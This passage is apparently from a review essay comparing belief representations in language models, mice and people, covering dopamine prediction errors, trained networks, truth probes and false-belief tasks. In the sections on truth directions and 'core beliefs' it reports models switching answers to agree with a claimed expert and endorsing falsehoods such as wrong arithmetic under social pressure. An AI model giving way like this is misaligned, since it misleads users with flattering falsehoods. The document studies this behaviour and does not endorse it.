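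Linear probes could predict these ratings from the model's activations while it processed the story without any question about emotions. The typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers added a direction associated with sadness to the activations, the ratings for sadness and anger rose and those for happiness fell. Unlike the experiments with letters, this intervention provides evidence that the model uses the information.

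Each rating is the average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. A model that was certain the answer was 5 would get the same score as one split evenly between 0 and 10. A belief state would distinguish these two cases, so the ratings track a changing judgement but don't show that the model represents its own uncertainty.

Bigelow and colleagues also measured the distances between the six emotions in a two-dimensional map of the model's ratings and compared them with distances from a 1977 study in which people had rated emotion words for pleasantness and arousal. The correlation was 0.93. But six emotions give only 15 distances, and the model could have inherited the match from its training text, in which people describe emotions.

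### Mice waiting for a reward

Mice can't inherit anything from text, and their brains have to predict events that matter to them, such as food. Some neurons in the midbrain release dopamine in a pattern that resembles a reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV′ − V

Here r is the reward received now, V is the total future reward expected before it, and V′ is the total expected one step later. The factor γ, slightly less than 1, gives distant rewards less weight. A fully expected reward produces little error, and the error grows as the reward becomes more surprising.

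Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time*, recorded from these neurons in two tasks. In both, mice smelled an odour that predicted a drop of liquid between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. The reward always came in Task 1 but was left out of one trial in ten in Task 2, and the mice had no cue to distinguish those trials from the rest.

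The longer a mouse waits in Task 1, the more imminent the reward must be. The dopamine response to the reward was accordingly smaller when the reward came late. In Task 2, a long wait is also evidence that no reward is coming. Only about 5 percent of rewards arrive as late as 2.8 seconds, so for a mouse that is still waiting just before then, the chance that the trial is a rewarded one is roughly

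(0.9 × 0.048) / (0.9 × 0.048 + 0.1) ≈ 0.30

compared with 0.90 when it smelled the odour. A late reward should therefore be more surprising than an early one, and in Task 2 the dopamine response did increase with the delay.

Other experiments support the idea that mice infer hidden states. In *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* (Babayan and colleagues, 2018), 11 mice received blocks of five trials, and the same odour preceded a small reward in some blocks and a large one in others. The dopamine response changed during a block much as it would if the mice used the first reward to infer which kind of block they were in. In *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* (2024), mice chose between two options. Dopamine release related to one option also reflected the outcomes of choosing the other, as it should if the outcomes of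 both were evidence about the same hidden state. An animal that only learned the value of each option would revise its estimate for an option only after choosing it.

Mice may make some of these inferences in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018), in *The Medial Prefrontal Cortex Shapes Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors under State Uncertainty*, repeated the two odour tasks with this region inactivated. The dopamine responses in Task 2 came to resemble those in Task 1, as if the mice no longer allowed for a missing reward. Their expectations about when a reward would arrive were unaffected, so different circuits may handle uncertainty about whether a reward will come and uncertainty about when it will.

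### Networks trained to predict reward

This evidence doesn't prove that mouse brains calculate belief states, because a brain might learn to predict reward directly from its history of odours and rewards. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, tested whether that would be enough. For each of the two odour tasks, they trained 12 recurrent networks with 50 units each. The networks received signals for odour and reward and learned to estimate V, the expected future reward. The training signals did not include hidden states or their probabilities.

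After training, the networks' prediction errors had the same pattern as the mouse recordings, decreasing as the delay grew in Task 1 and increasing as it grew in Task 2. They were also almost identical to those of a model that first calculates the exact belief state and then estimates reward from it. The networks did equally well on the task with small and large rewards.

Hennig and colleagues then looked for belief states inside the networks. They divided the tasks into 25 hidden states, one for each fifth of a second of waiting for a reward or for the next odour, and used linear regression to predict the probability of each state from the networks' activations. The table gives the share of the variance in these probabilities that the regression explained in new trials.

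| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Task 2 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Training to estimate one number made all 25 networks more belief-like, but the regression already reached about three fifths of the final figures before training. An untrained recurrent network has random weights, and an odour sets off activity that fades at different rates in different units. This fading activity contains information about how long ago the odour came, and a regression can combine activity across units to approximate many targets, including a belief state.

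The echoes of earlier inputs were even more useful when the random weights were carefully chosen. Hennig and colleagues trained only the final step, which turns the activations into an estimate of reward. These networks estimated reward nearly as well as the fully trained ones and reproduced the dopamine patterns. The researchers could also read belief states from them.

The trained and untrained networks differed more clearly in how their activity changed over time. In Task 2, an ideal observer who has smelled the odour but received no reward is certain after about 3 seconds that none is coming, and goes back to waiting for the next odour. The trained networks returned to their resting state at about the right time. The untrained networks with the best random weights took about 200 steps, or 40 seconds, to do so after either an odour or a reward. In every trained network, an odour had a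 longer-lasting effect than a reward, which matches the ideal observer's beliefs.

### Good predictions without belief-like states

Hennig and colleagues also varied the size of the networks. Two units were enough to estimate reward accurately, but the regression explained much less of the variance in beliefs for these small networks than for large ones. Accurate reward estimates therefore did not require a belief-like representation, at least by this measure.

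The measure puts small networks at a disadvantage, though. A linear map from two activations can only produce points on a plane, so it can't reproduce beliefs that vary in more dimensions, even if the two activations determine those beliefs completely. In the odour tasks, the whole belief state depends only on whether an odour or a reward came last and how long ago it came. A small network could hold both facts in a form that a linear regression would miss. The result is therefore evidence that reward prediction doesn't require a particular arrangement of beliefs, but weaker evidence that it doesn't require the information in them.

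This fits the theorems about memory, which require an agent to distinguish only the histories that matter for its tasks. Estimating one kind of reward is a narrow task. Hennig and colleagues point out that a belief state would be enough for any task in the same environment, so it could be more useful to an animal that needs to find water when thirsty and food when hungry. An animal with many goals may therefore need states that are more belief-like than those of a network with one goal, but these experiments did not test that.

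An explicit belief calculation, a trained network and a random network with a trained output all produced the same pattern of prediction errors, so we can learn little from the dopamine recordings about what happens inside a mouse. The networks and the mice match in this one signal, and Hennig and colleagues did not compare the networks' hidden activity with that of mouse neurons. The comparison supports the claim that networks and mice arrive at similar predictions, but not the much stronger claim that they represent beliefs in similar ways.

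Hennig and colleagues suggest a way to test the stronger claim. If the mouse cortex works like the trained networks, its response to an odour should last longer in Task 1 than in Task 2, and longer than its response to a reward. If it works more like a random network with a trained output, its activity should fade in much the same way in both tasks and after both events.

### People on a virtual safari

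Chan, Niv and Norman (2016), in *A Probability Distribution over Latent Causes, in the Orbitofrontal Cortex*, looked for the belief state itself in people. Thirty-two volunteers went on a virtual safari in a reserve with four sectors. Every sector had the same five kinds of animal but in different proportions, which the volunteers learned from experience. Then, in a scanner, they saw sequences of one to six animals, each sequence from an unknown sector. After each sequence, they had to say which of two sectors was more likely or, on some trials, less likely.

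The researchers picked the two sectors at random, so remembering only the most probable sector was not enough. The volunteers answered correctly 67 percent of the time, and did almost as well when the most probable sector was not one of the options (66 percent) as when it was (69 percent). Their answers fitted Bayes' rule better than simpler strategies, such as adding up how common each animal was in a sector instead of multiplying the probabilities.

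Chan and colleagues focused on part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. Using representational similarity analysis, they tested whether moments with similar beliefs had similar patterns of activity across about 100 voxels. They ran the same test for other things the region might represent.

| What the region might represent | Match with brain patterns |
|---|---|
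| Logarithms of the four probabilities | 0.0141 |
| Order of the sectors, from most to least probable | 0.0122 |
| The four probabilities themselves | 0.0122 |
| The most probable sector only | 0.0096 |
| Overall uncertainty | 0.0089 |
| The animal on the screen | 0.0003 |

The logarithms ranked first, beating each alternative in at least 95 percent of the samples the researchers drew from their data. Logarithms would be convenient for a brain because they turn multiplication into addition, as the child's running count of reports does.

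The matches are tiny, however, on a scale where a perfect match is 1. Noise in the scans must account for some of this, but Chan and colleagues don't estimate the highest match that the noise would allow. Time had a larger effect than belief, with a match of −0.036, because patterns from neighbouring moments tended to be unlike each other. This can't explain the positive match for belief, since neighbouring moments had similar beliefs and the effect of time would have lowered that match. But the belief signal is faint compared with other influences on the scans.

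The lead over the alternatives is also narrow. The volunteers could answer every question knowing only how the sectors ranked in probability. They would need more than the ranking to revise their beliefs correctly after the next animal, which is a reason to expect a fuller representation, but the ranking alone matched the scans almost as well.

Other imaging studies agree that people represent hidden states, but they disagree about where the brain represents the probabilities of those states. Schuck, Cai and colleagues (2016), in *Human Orbitofrontal Cortex Represents a Cognitive Map of State Space*, found that orbitofrontal activity encodes the current state of a task and that this encoding is related to performance. *Control of entropy in neural models of environmental state* (2019) also describes the middle part of this region as a likely site for a probabilistic model of the world. But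 *The parieto-occipital cortex is a candidate neural substrate for the human ability* (2024) points to an area towards the back of the left hemisphere, where activity tracked the probability that people assigned to a hidden state, including their systematic errors. These findings need not conflict, because one area could become more active as a state becomes more probable while another represents several states in a pattern of activity.

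### Comparing people with networks

Chan and colleagues compared brain activity with probabilities they had calculated, and Shai and colleagues did the same with a transformer's activations. Both found some resemblance to the ideal belief state, but this is very weak evidence that people and transformers resemble each other. Even if a network's states on the safari task were arranged exactly like the logarithms of the ideal probabilities, their match with the orbitofrontal patterns would still be 0.0141.

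The two results also differ in the form the belief takes. The brain patterns fitted the logarithms of the probabilities slightly better than the probabilities themselves, while Shai and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a linear map. Both forms carry the same information but space it differently. A change from 0.01 to 0.02 is much smaller than a change from 0.4 to 0.8 in probability, but the two changes are equal in logarithms. The contrast may only reflect the different tasks and methods, but it can't count as evidence of a shared form.

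The safari task would suit a comparison of people and networks, because a network could learn from the same sequences of animals without any human text. Researchers could train networks to predict the next animal and compare their activations with each volunteer's scans. A match would support convergence only if trained networks matched the scans better than untrained ones, since Hennig and colleagues could read belief states from both. The activations would also have to explain patterns in the scans that the calculated probabilities don't. Otherwise the match would show only that people and networks both approximate Bayes' rule, not that they do so in a similar way.

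## Signals of truth and falsehood inside language models and people

The virtual safari didn't require anyone to judge whether a sentence was true. People do this all the time, and a chatbot has to do something like it whenever a user asks whether a claim is correct. The chatbot could have memorised what people usually say about that claim, so a right answer doesn't prove that it has a truth signal, an internal mark of true or false on which its answers depend.

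### Why predicting text might reward tracking truth

Sceptics doubt that a language model could have such a signal. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Murray Shanahan's argument that a bare language model has no real knowledge, because it only ever predicts how a sequence continues. They reply that this confuses what a model is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people track the truth about some things because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. This reply allows for a truth signal, but it doesn't explain why predicting text would produce one when much text is false.

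*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why models encode truth. If false claims tend to occur together, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

They tested this in an artificial world. Each training example named two subjects and gave an attribute for each, as in "France, Paris; Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. If there are many possible attributes, knowing which kind of example it is saves a model, on average,

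H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second attribute. That is 1 bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. The small saving was still enough. With ρ at 0.99, a one-layer transformer memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training, and went on predicting them confidently even after a false first claim. After about 7,500 batches, a linear probe could suddenly tell true examples from false ones. At roughly the same time, the model became less confident of the correct attribute after a false claim.

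The signal came from the network comparing the attribute it had memorised for the first subject with the one in the text. In a simplified version of the network, the two cancel out if they agree, which leaves a shorter activation vector. The next step rescales every vector to the same length, so the part that predicts the second attribute ends up larger after a true claim than after a false one, and the prediction is more confident.

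The evidence from natural text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels mark events that did not happen, and an accurate article can include such events, for example by reporting that a minister did not resign. An experiment on the language model Llama 3 8B is more persuasive. The model gave the correct last word of a factual sentence about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues then added the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences to the model's activations, and the probability of the correct word tended to rise again.

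In the artificial world, the "true" attribute is just the one that usually goes with a subject in the training data. A model trained on text full of a popular misconception might mark the misconception as true. This is no objection to calling the signal belief-like, since beliefs can be false, but it makes it hard to tell whether the signal tracks truth or what people usually say.

### Four criteria for a belief-like signal

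Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a truth signal to count as belief-like, and a signal can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy, meaning that the signal should mostly agree with the facts on subjects the model ought to know about. One reason for attributing beliefs to a model is to explain why it performs so well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

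A coherent signal that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false and paraphrases of the original sentence as true. It should mark "Paris is in France and Proust was French" as true only if it marks both parts as true. Theories of rational belief require this coherence, and without it nobody could say what the model believes. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, the signal should mark exactly one of "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" as true. However, the opinions of most Westerners are also fairly coherent, so a coherent signal might track those opinions rather than the truth.

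Uniformity requires the same signal, read in the same way, for cities, numbers and every other subject. This matters in practice because a uniform signal would let researchers read off a model's beliefs about questions they can't answer themselves. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject might have beliefs in some sense, but it wouldn't have a single representation of truth. Uniformity is not enough either, since a signal for whether a sentence contains the word "not" works for every subject but doesn't track whether the sentence is true.

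The last criterion, use, reflects the idea that beliefs guide action, and it is the hardest to check. If a researcher changes a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". Researchers can't make such a simple prediction about belief, because true beliefs are as useful for deceiving someone as for informing them. Use also isn't enough to make a representation a belief, since models use their representations of grammar too.

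### From truth probes to truth directions

The first truth probes each relied on one criterion. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained theirs on sentences labelled true or false, which tests accuracy. Burns and colleagues (2022) used no labels and instead looked for a probe whose probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to about 1, such as 0.9 and 0.1. Herrmann and Levinstein found that neither kind worked on negated sentences. The accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's probes fell to roughly chance on negated common facts, even after some training on other negated sentences.

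Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a single direction in activation space that separates true sentences from false ones. Their simplest probe subtracts the average activations for false sentences from the average for true ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks how much of the probes' success the wording of the sentences could explain, using a classifier that sees only the words. Probes trained on number comparisons were 97 percent accurate on claims about Spanish vocabulary, while the wording classifier scored 49 percent, so shared wording alone can't explain the probes' accuracy. But when the probes were trained only on "larger than" sentences, their accuracy on "smaller than" sentences was 55 percent in a model with 70 billion weights and 7 percent in one with 13 billion. The 7 percent score is so far below chance that the probe must have been consistently backwards, as it would be if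 it had learned to detect whether the first number was larger.

Bürger and colleagues (2024) proposed an account that explains how a probe can be backwards. They describe the activations for a sentence as

**a** = **μ** + τ**g** + τp**q**

where **μ** is an average, τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The direction **g** marks truth in general, while **q** marks it in opposite ways for affirmative and negated sentences. A probe that learns from affirmative sentences therefore picks up **g** + **q**, but true and false negated sentences differ along **g** − **q**. How well the probe separates them depends on

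(**g** + **q**) · (**g** − **q**) = |**g**|² − |**q**|²

If **g** is longer than **q**, the probe also works on negated sentences. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance on those sentences, and if **q** is longer, it labels the true ones false and the false ones true.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all three situations at different depths of one 32-layer model. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classified such sentences almost perfectly but labelled almost all negated ones backwards. At layer 7, **q** accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and **g** for about 10 percent. By layer 12 their shares were equal, and in the middle of the network **g** dominated and the probes worked on both kinds of sentence. Some failures under negation may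 therefore occur only because researchers probed too early a layer.

### How general are the truth directions?

Other failures persist in later layers. Poulis and colleagues also tested claims about lists of five cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany". A probe's score was the chance that it rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore carried the information for lists of five, but in a different direction than for lists of two. With two- and three-step arithmetic, true and false claims were mixed together in the activations. The researchers didn't check whether the models could do this arithmetic, and if a model can't, it has no belief about the answer for a probe to detect.

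Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also changed the truth direction, making it almost perpendicular to the one for the bare sentence. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions. Reading a claim and judging it may be different operations for these models, which were all small (2 to 9 billion weights).

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 70 billion weights on true and false claims about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind of claim worked well on the others, but they scored about 0.55, little better than guessing, when the model had switched its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on every kind of example worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has truth directions ranging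 from some that work everywhere to some that work for only one subject.

A direction that works everywhere could still be a sum of several specialised signals, though, rather than one general signal. Ying and colleagues' interventions suggest that it is. In a smaller model, pushing the activations along most of the specialised directions multiplied the ratio of the probability of correct answers to that of wrong ones by about 1.05 on average. Pushing them along the general direction multiplied it by about 0.93. These are small effects, and the questions were all factual, which favours directions learned from facts. Still, the signals that best meet the criterion of uniformity do badly on the criterion of use, where signals that aren't uniform do better.

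Some truth directions hold up better under change. In *Social Priors* (2026), a truth direction from one model still worked in 15 retrained versions, with a median score of 0.96. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that rewriting medical claims in a different style left the truth direction largely intact, although negation and a change of source material caused failures.

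The strongest evidence that language models use belief-like representations comes from *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), which counts any representation that guides a model's response as a belief, whether or not the model holds it true. If a prompt asserts that the capital of France is New York and then asks for the capital, representations of Paris and New York compete. The researchers amplified the losing representation while the model was reasoning. Across two models and two kinds of question, this moved the model's preference between the answers in the intended direction in 67 to 85 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. These representations therefore affect the answer, but the model could be choosing whichever is stronger without marking any claim as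 true or false.

### One degree of belief behind many answers

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because they consider its behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs, and because a model can't collect winnings from a bet. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, still learned a good deal from behaviour. They gave models up to 500 cases from each of three settings: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might secretly be the werewolf in a game, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For each case they asked 16 separate questions, some for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or take a bet at given odds.

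They then supposed that one number z, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision,

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z)

where logit(z) is ln(z/(1 − z)), and α and β are constants for that question. The answer tips from no to yes where the right-hand side is zero, and β sets how sharply. Suppose the instruction is to test a patient if the chance of disease is at least one third. A model that follows it exactly has α = 0.69β. If its degree of belief is 0.5, it says yes 80 percent of the time when β is 2, and almost always when β is 10.

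Smolin and Wilder inferred a single hidden number, z, from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the answer to one direct request for a probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often required more certainty when the same decision was presented as a bet, but this inconsistency was largely absent in the strongest model.

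This is good evidence that a model's answers to different questions about one event are coherent, and it shows that the same degree of belief is reflected in what the model reports and what it chooses. It isn't evidence of accuracy, because z could be consistently wrong. It also doesn't show that the model stores z, since every question included the full details of the case and the model could work out its answer afresh each time. The researchers also had two of the models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before, so a model's belief about a case depends partly on the particular conversation.

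### Talking a model out of arithmetic

Some human beliefs hardly depend on the conversation. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, asked whether models protect claims that much else depends on, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 or that the Earth is round. They put eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 through 20 turns of pressure. The pressure included appeals to friendship and general doubts about whether a model can know anything, but no evidence against the claims. Every model at some point either endorsed a false claim or suspended judgement. Some of the newer models held out longer and resisted appeals to friendship that had worked on their predecessors.

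The results don't show how often models give way. Sokol and colleagues recorded a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in any of five runs. A model that gives way at that turn in only one run out of 20 would still be recorded as giving way about 23 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The study also didn't test people, who might well say the Earth is flat just to end such a conversation.

Sokol and colleagues suggest probing a model at the moment it gives in, to see whether its truth signal changes along with its words. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, ordinary truth probes did badly when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user, so a probe for this purpose would also need training on such cases.

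### Belief and disbelief in the brain

In 2008 Harris, Sheth and Cohen scanned people's brains while they judged statements about mathematics, geography, religion, ethics and their own lives to be true, false or undecidable. According to *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* (Bruns, Scholz and colleagues, 2025), the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, was more active for statements that people believed than for those they disbelieved. The study's main weakness, according to the same paper, was that the researchers hadn't asked how certain people were of their judgements, so the difference might have reflected certainty rather than belief.

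Gerchen and colleagues (2024) asked participants separately how certain they were. They found a similar difference between belief and disbelief, but the strongest effect was for uncertainty, higher up in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex. Bruns and colleagues, from the same group, then had 27 people judge statements such as "I am lazy" about themselves, someone close to them and Angela Merkel. The same two areas responded, one to belief and the other to uncertainty. This suggests that the brain processes judgments of whether a claim is true and confidence in those judgments at least partly separately.

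The separation is imperfect, because people were more certain of the statements they judged true (75 percent certain on average, versus 70). Bruns and colleagues also didn't measure how flattering the adjectives were. The ventromedial area responds to reward and to positive thoughts about oneself, and people tend to accept flattering descriptions of themselves. The apparent belief signal could therefore partly reflect how pleasant the statements were, much as the early probes had picked up something that only correlated with truth.

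### The four criteria applied to people

The imaging studies sorted statements by whether each person judged them to be true, so accuracy here would mean matching that person's judgement. Most truth probes are instead trained on whether statements are actually true. Sorting by judgement is better for studying belief, because beliefs can be mistaken, and researchers could do the same with models by using each model's own answers. But a difference in average brain activity between believed and disbelieved statements doesn't show how accurately a scan could identify any single belief.

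People's beliefs are not fully coherent. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, most people who read a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Smolin and Wilder point out that people show the same inconsistencies that critics fault in language models, including contradictory choices when the same problem is framed differently. For this reason, Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence to make it useful to talk about beliefs. Whether the brain's signal is coherent is a separate question. A coherent signal should respond in opposite ways to "I am lazy" and "I am not lazy", and testing that would require the kind of negated sentences on which many probes failed.

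The evidence that belief works the same way across topics looks better. In *The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief* (2009), Harris and other colleagues compared religious with nonreligious statements and concluded that the difference between believing and disbelieving "appears to transcend content". But Howlett and Paulus (2015), in *The Neural Basis of Testable and Non-Testable Beliefs*, scanned 14 adults and found that a statement's testability does matter for some brain areas. Even where belief involves the same area for every topic, the signals may differ, because each voxel pools a great many neurons. Finding a shared area is a bit like finding that truth probes for every topic work at the same layer of a model. To show a shared signal, researchers would have to train a probe on scans of people judging one topic, such as arithmetic, and test it on scans of the same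 people judging another, such as ethics.

The best evidence on whether the brain uses a signal of truth or falsehood comes from injuries, since nobody can swap one belief for another in a person's brain. Asp and colleagues reported in 2012 that damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex makes people more likely to believe misleading advertisements. That fits the idea that this area helps to mark claims as false, but an injury affects much more than one signal.

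By these criteria alone, the case for a single truth signal is weaker for people than for language models. We still say people have beliefs, because the evidence for them comes mostly from what people say and do. So if a model fails the criteria, we have more reason to doubt that it has a single readable truth signal than to doubt that it has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require such an inner representation.

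### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies compares a model's truth signal with a person's. We would learn very little from the obvious method, which is to give both the same statements and apply representational similarity analysis. Suppose each system represents all the true statements at one point and all the false ones at another. If the two systems agree about which statements are true, the distances between statements will match perfectly, even if the systems have nothing else in common.

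A better comparison would look at where each signal fails. Ying and colleagues' method produces a table of how well a probe trained on one kind of claim works on each of the others. Researchers could make the same table from brain scans and check whether the same pairs of claim types fail in people and in models. The statements would need affirmative and negated versions and ratings of certainty and pleasantness. They should also include common misconceptions and claims on which the person and the model disagree. Otherwise the two signals could match simply because both follow the facts.

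Even then, a language model could have inherited the pattern from people's writing. An experiment using Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial world could avoid this problem. Volunteers could memorise its invented facts from examples that are occasionally false, then judge new examples in a scanner, while small networks learn from the same material.

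## How language models and brains represent another person's belief

Most people and most capable language models can solve false-belief tasks, such as saying where Sally will look for her marble. Psychologists have given these tasks to people in brain scanners and to patients with electrodes in their brains, and computer scientists have given them to models whose activations they can read and change. Attributed belief is therefore the easiest kind of belief representation to compare between people and models.

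### Beliefs and photographs in the brain

To think about Sally's belief, people must remember a situation that no longer exists, and a brain region might respond to that effort rather than to belief. Researchers therefore compare false beliefs with false photographs. Suppose someone photographs the marble in the basket before Anne moves it to the box. The photograph is now out of date, like Sally's belief, but people can say where the marble is in the photograph without thinking about anyone's mind.

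Sahin and colleagues write that imaging studies consistently link reasoning about mental states to the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear. The junction responds substantially more to false beliefs than to the same content in a photograph, map or sign. The meta-analysis *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* also found the strongest effect around this junction across 25 studies of false-belief reasoning.

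The temporoparietal junction seems to respond more to what someone believes than to whether they are mistaken. In *Right Temporoparietal Junction Encodes Inferred Visual Knowledge of Others* (2022), Bio, Guterstam and colleagues had people judge what a cartoon character knew about a display in front of it. When the character appeared to see the display change, activity in the right junction reflected the change. Sahin and colleagues cite this as evidence that the region's activity patterns carry the content of another person's mental state, whether true or false.

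Recordings from single neurons suggest that the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex registers the difference between true and false beliefs. *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models* (Jamali, Williams and Cai, 2023) describes 212 neurons recorded from this region while patients answered questions about short stories. In one pair of stories, Ned either sees or misses the wind blowing an apple off a tree. Forty-nine of the neurons fired at consistently different rates for true and false beliefs, although the stories varied widely. Many neurons also responded differently to questions about beliefs than to questions about physical representations, which could likewise be accurate or out of date.

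### How specialised are these regions?

The temporoparietal junction also becomes active when people recall past events or turn their attention to something unexpected. One study had suggested that thinking about minds and redirecting attention use the same part of the right junction. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, scanned people at higher resolution and concluded that the two tasks use separate but neighbouring parts. The results of Igelström, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, partly supported both views. One part of the right junction was active in all five of their tasks, while other parts were specific to redirecting attention, spotting rare targets or attributing beliefs.

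False photographs may also be an inadequate control for false beliefs. When Sally is wrong about the marble, her belief conflicts with the participant's own. A false photograph also conflicts with the facts, but *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing* (Arioli, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2023) points out that there is no evidence that this controls for a conflict between two people's views. A brain region that responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs might therefore be detecting disagreement without representing what the other person believes. The paper cites experiments in which altering activity in the temporoparietal junction affected how people handled such conflicts but not how they represented others' mental states. On this view, the autistic children who pointed to the box might have had trouble registering that Sally's belief differed from theirs,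 even if they could represent her belief.

In Arioli and colleagues' own results, conflict between beliefs doesn't obviously explain why the right junction responds more to beliefs than to photographs. They pooled 17 studies that compared false beliefs with true ones, a contrast meant to isolate that conflict, and the results pointed to the left junction, while the right was linked to a mismatch between people's actions. But 17 studies is the recommended minimum for this kind of analysis, so it could easily have missed an effect in the right junction.

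Kolling, Braunsdorf and colleagues (2021) used a visual task instead of stories in *Constructing Others' Beliefs from One's Own Using Medial Frontal Cortex*. Twenty-eight people watched parts of a screen open one after another to reveal red and blue dots. A virtual partner sat on the other side of the screen and could see through only some of the openings. The participants then said which colour they had seen more of and predicted what the partner would say. The right answers often differed because the partner could not see some of the dots.

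The ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the real balance of colours whichever question participants were answering. Dorsomedial regions tracked either everything the participant had seen or only what the partner could also see, depending on the question. Dots that the partner couldn't see slightly biased participants' predictions about the partner.

The human evidence therefore supports some specialisation for other people's beliefs, alongside more general processes in the same area of the brain. It doesn't yet show which computation any of these regions performs.

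### Steering a model towards someone else's view

Researchers can test directly whether a language model's internal state affects its answer. Zhu and colleagues, whose probes could read both the facts and a barista's beliefs from a model's attention heads, also tried to change what the model said about her. They trained a probe to distinguish the four combinations of whether a claim is true and whether the barista believes it. They then pushed the activations of the most informative heads in the direction representing "she believes it, but it's false".

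Each scenario had a version in which the character saw the crucial event and one in which she missed it. The table shows the share of questions that each of two 7-billion-parameter models answered correctly.

| Model | True belief | False belief | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before steering | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mistral, after steering | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek, before steering | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
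| DeepSeek, after steering | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Before steering, Mistral mostly answered with the facts. Steering made it much better at telling the two versions apart, while steering the same heads in random directions made almost no difference. DeepSeek also improved on false beliefs, but it got both versions right barely more often than before. Steering seems mainly to have shifted its answers from the current facts to the old ones.

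The direction found with questions about beliefs also changed Mistral's answers to other kinds of questions. Its accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.40 when predicting what a character with a false belief would do, and from 0.22 to 0.38 when inferring a false belief from the character's actions. On the second task, however, its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 0.91 to 0.73. This is some evidence that several tasks share a representation of belief, but a general push away from the facts could explain part of these changes.

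Good performance on simple stories can also be fragile. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sclar and others, who generated deliberately difficult stories in which characters come and go, talk and move objects. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 9 percent right and Llama-3.1-70B got none. Adults sometimes fail altered versions of these tasks too, so fragility alone doesn't separate models from people. Steele and colleagues mention similar fragility in work by Bortoletto and others. Bortoletto and others also found that information about the facts appears in a model's earliest layers, while information about a character's beliefs appears only around the middle.

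### Looking back through the story

Probes and steering don't show how a model works out what a character believes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Nikhil Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes one procedure. Suppose a story says that Anne puts the marble in the box and Ben puts the hat in the basket, and the model is asked where Ben thinks the hat is.

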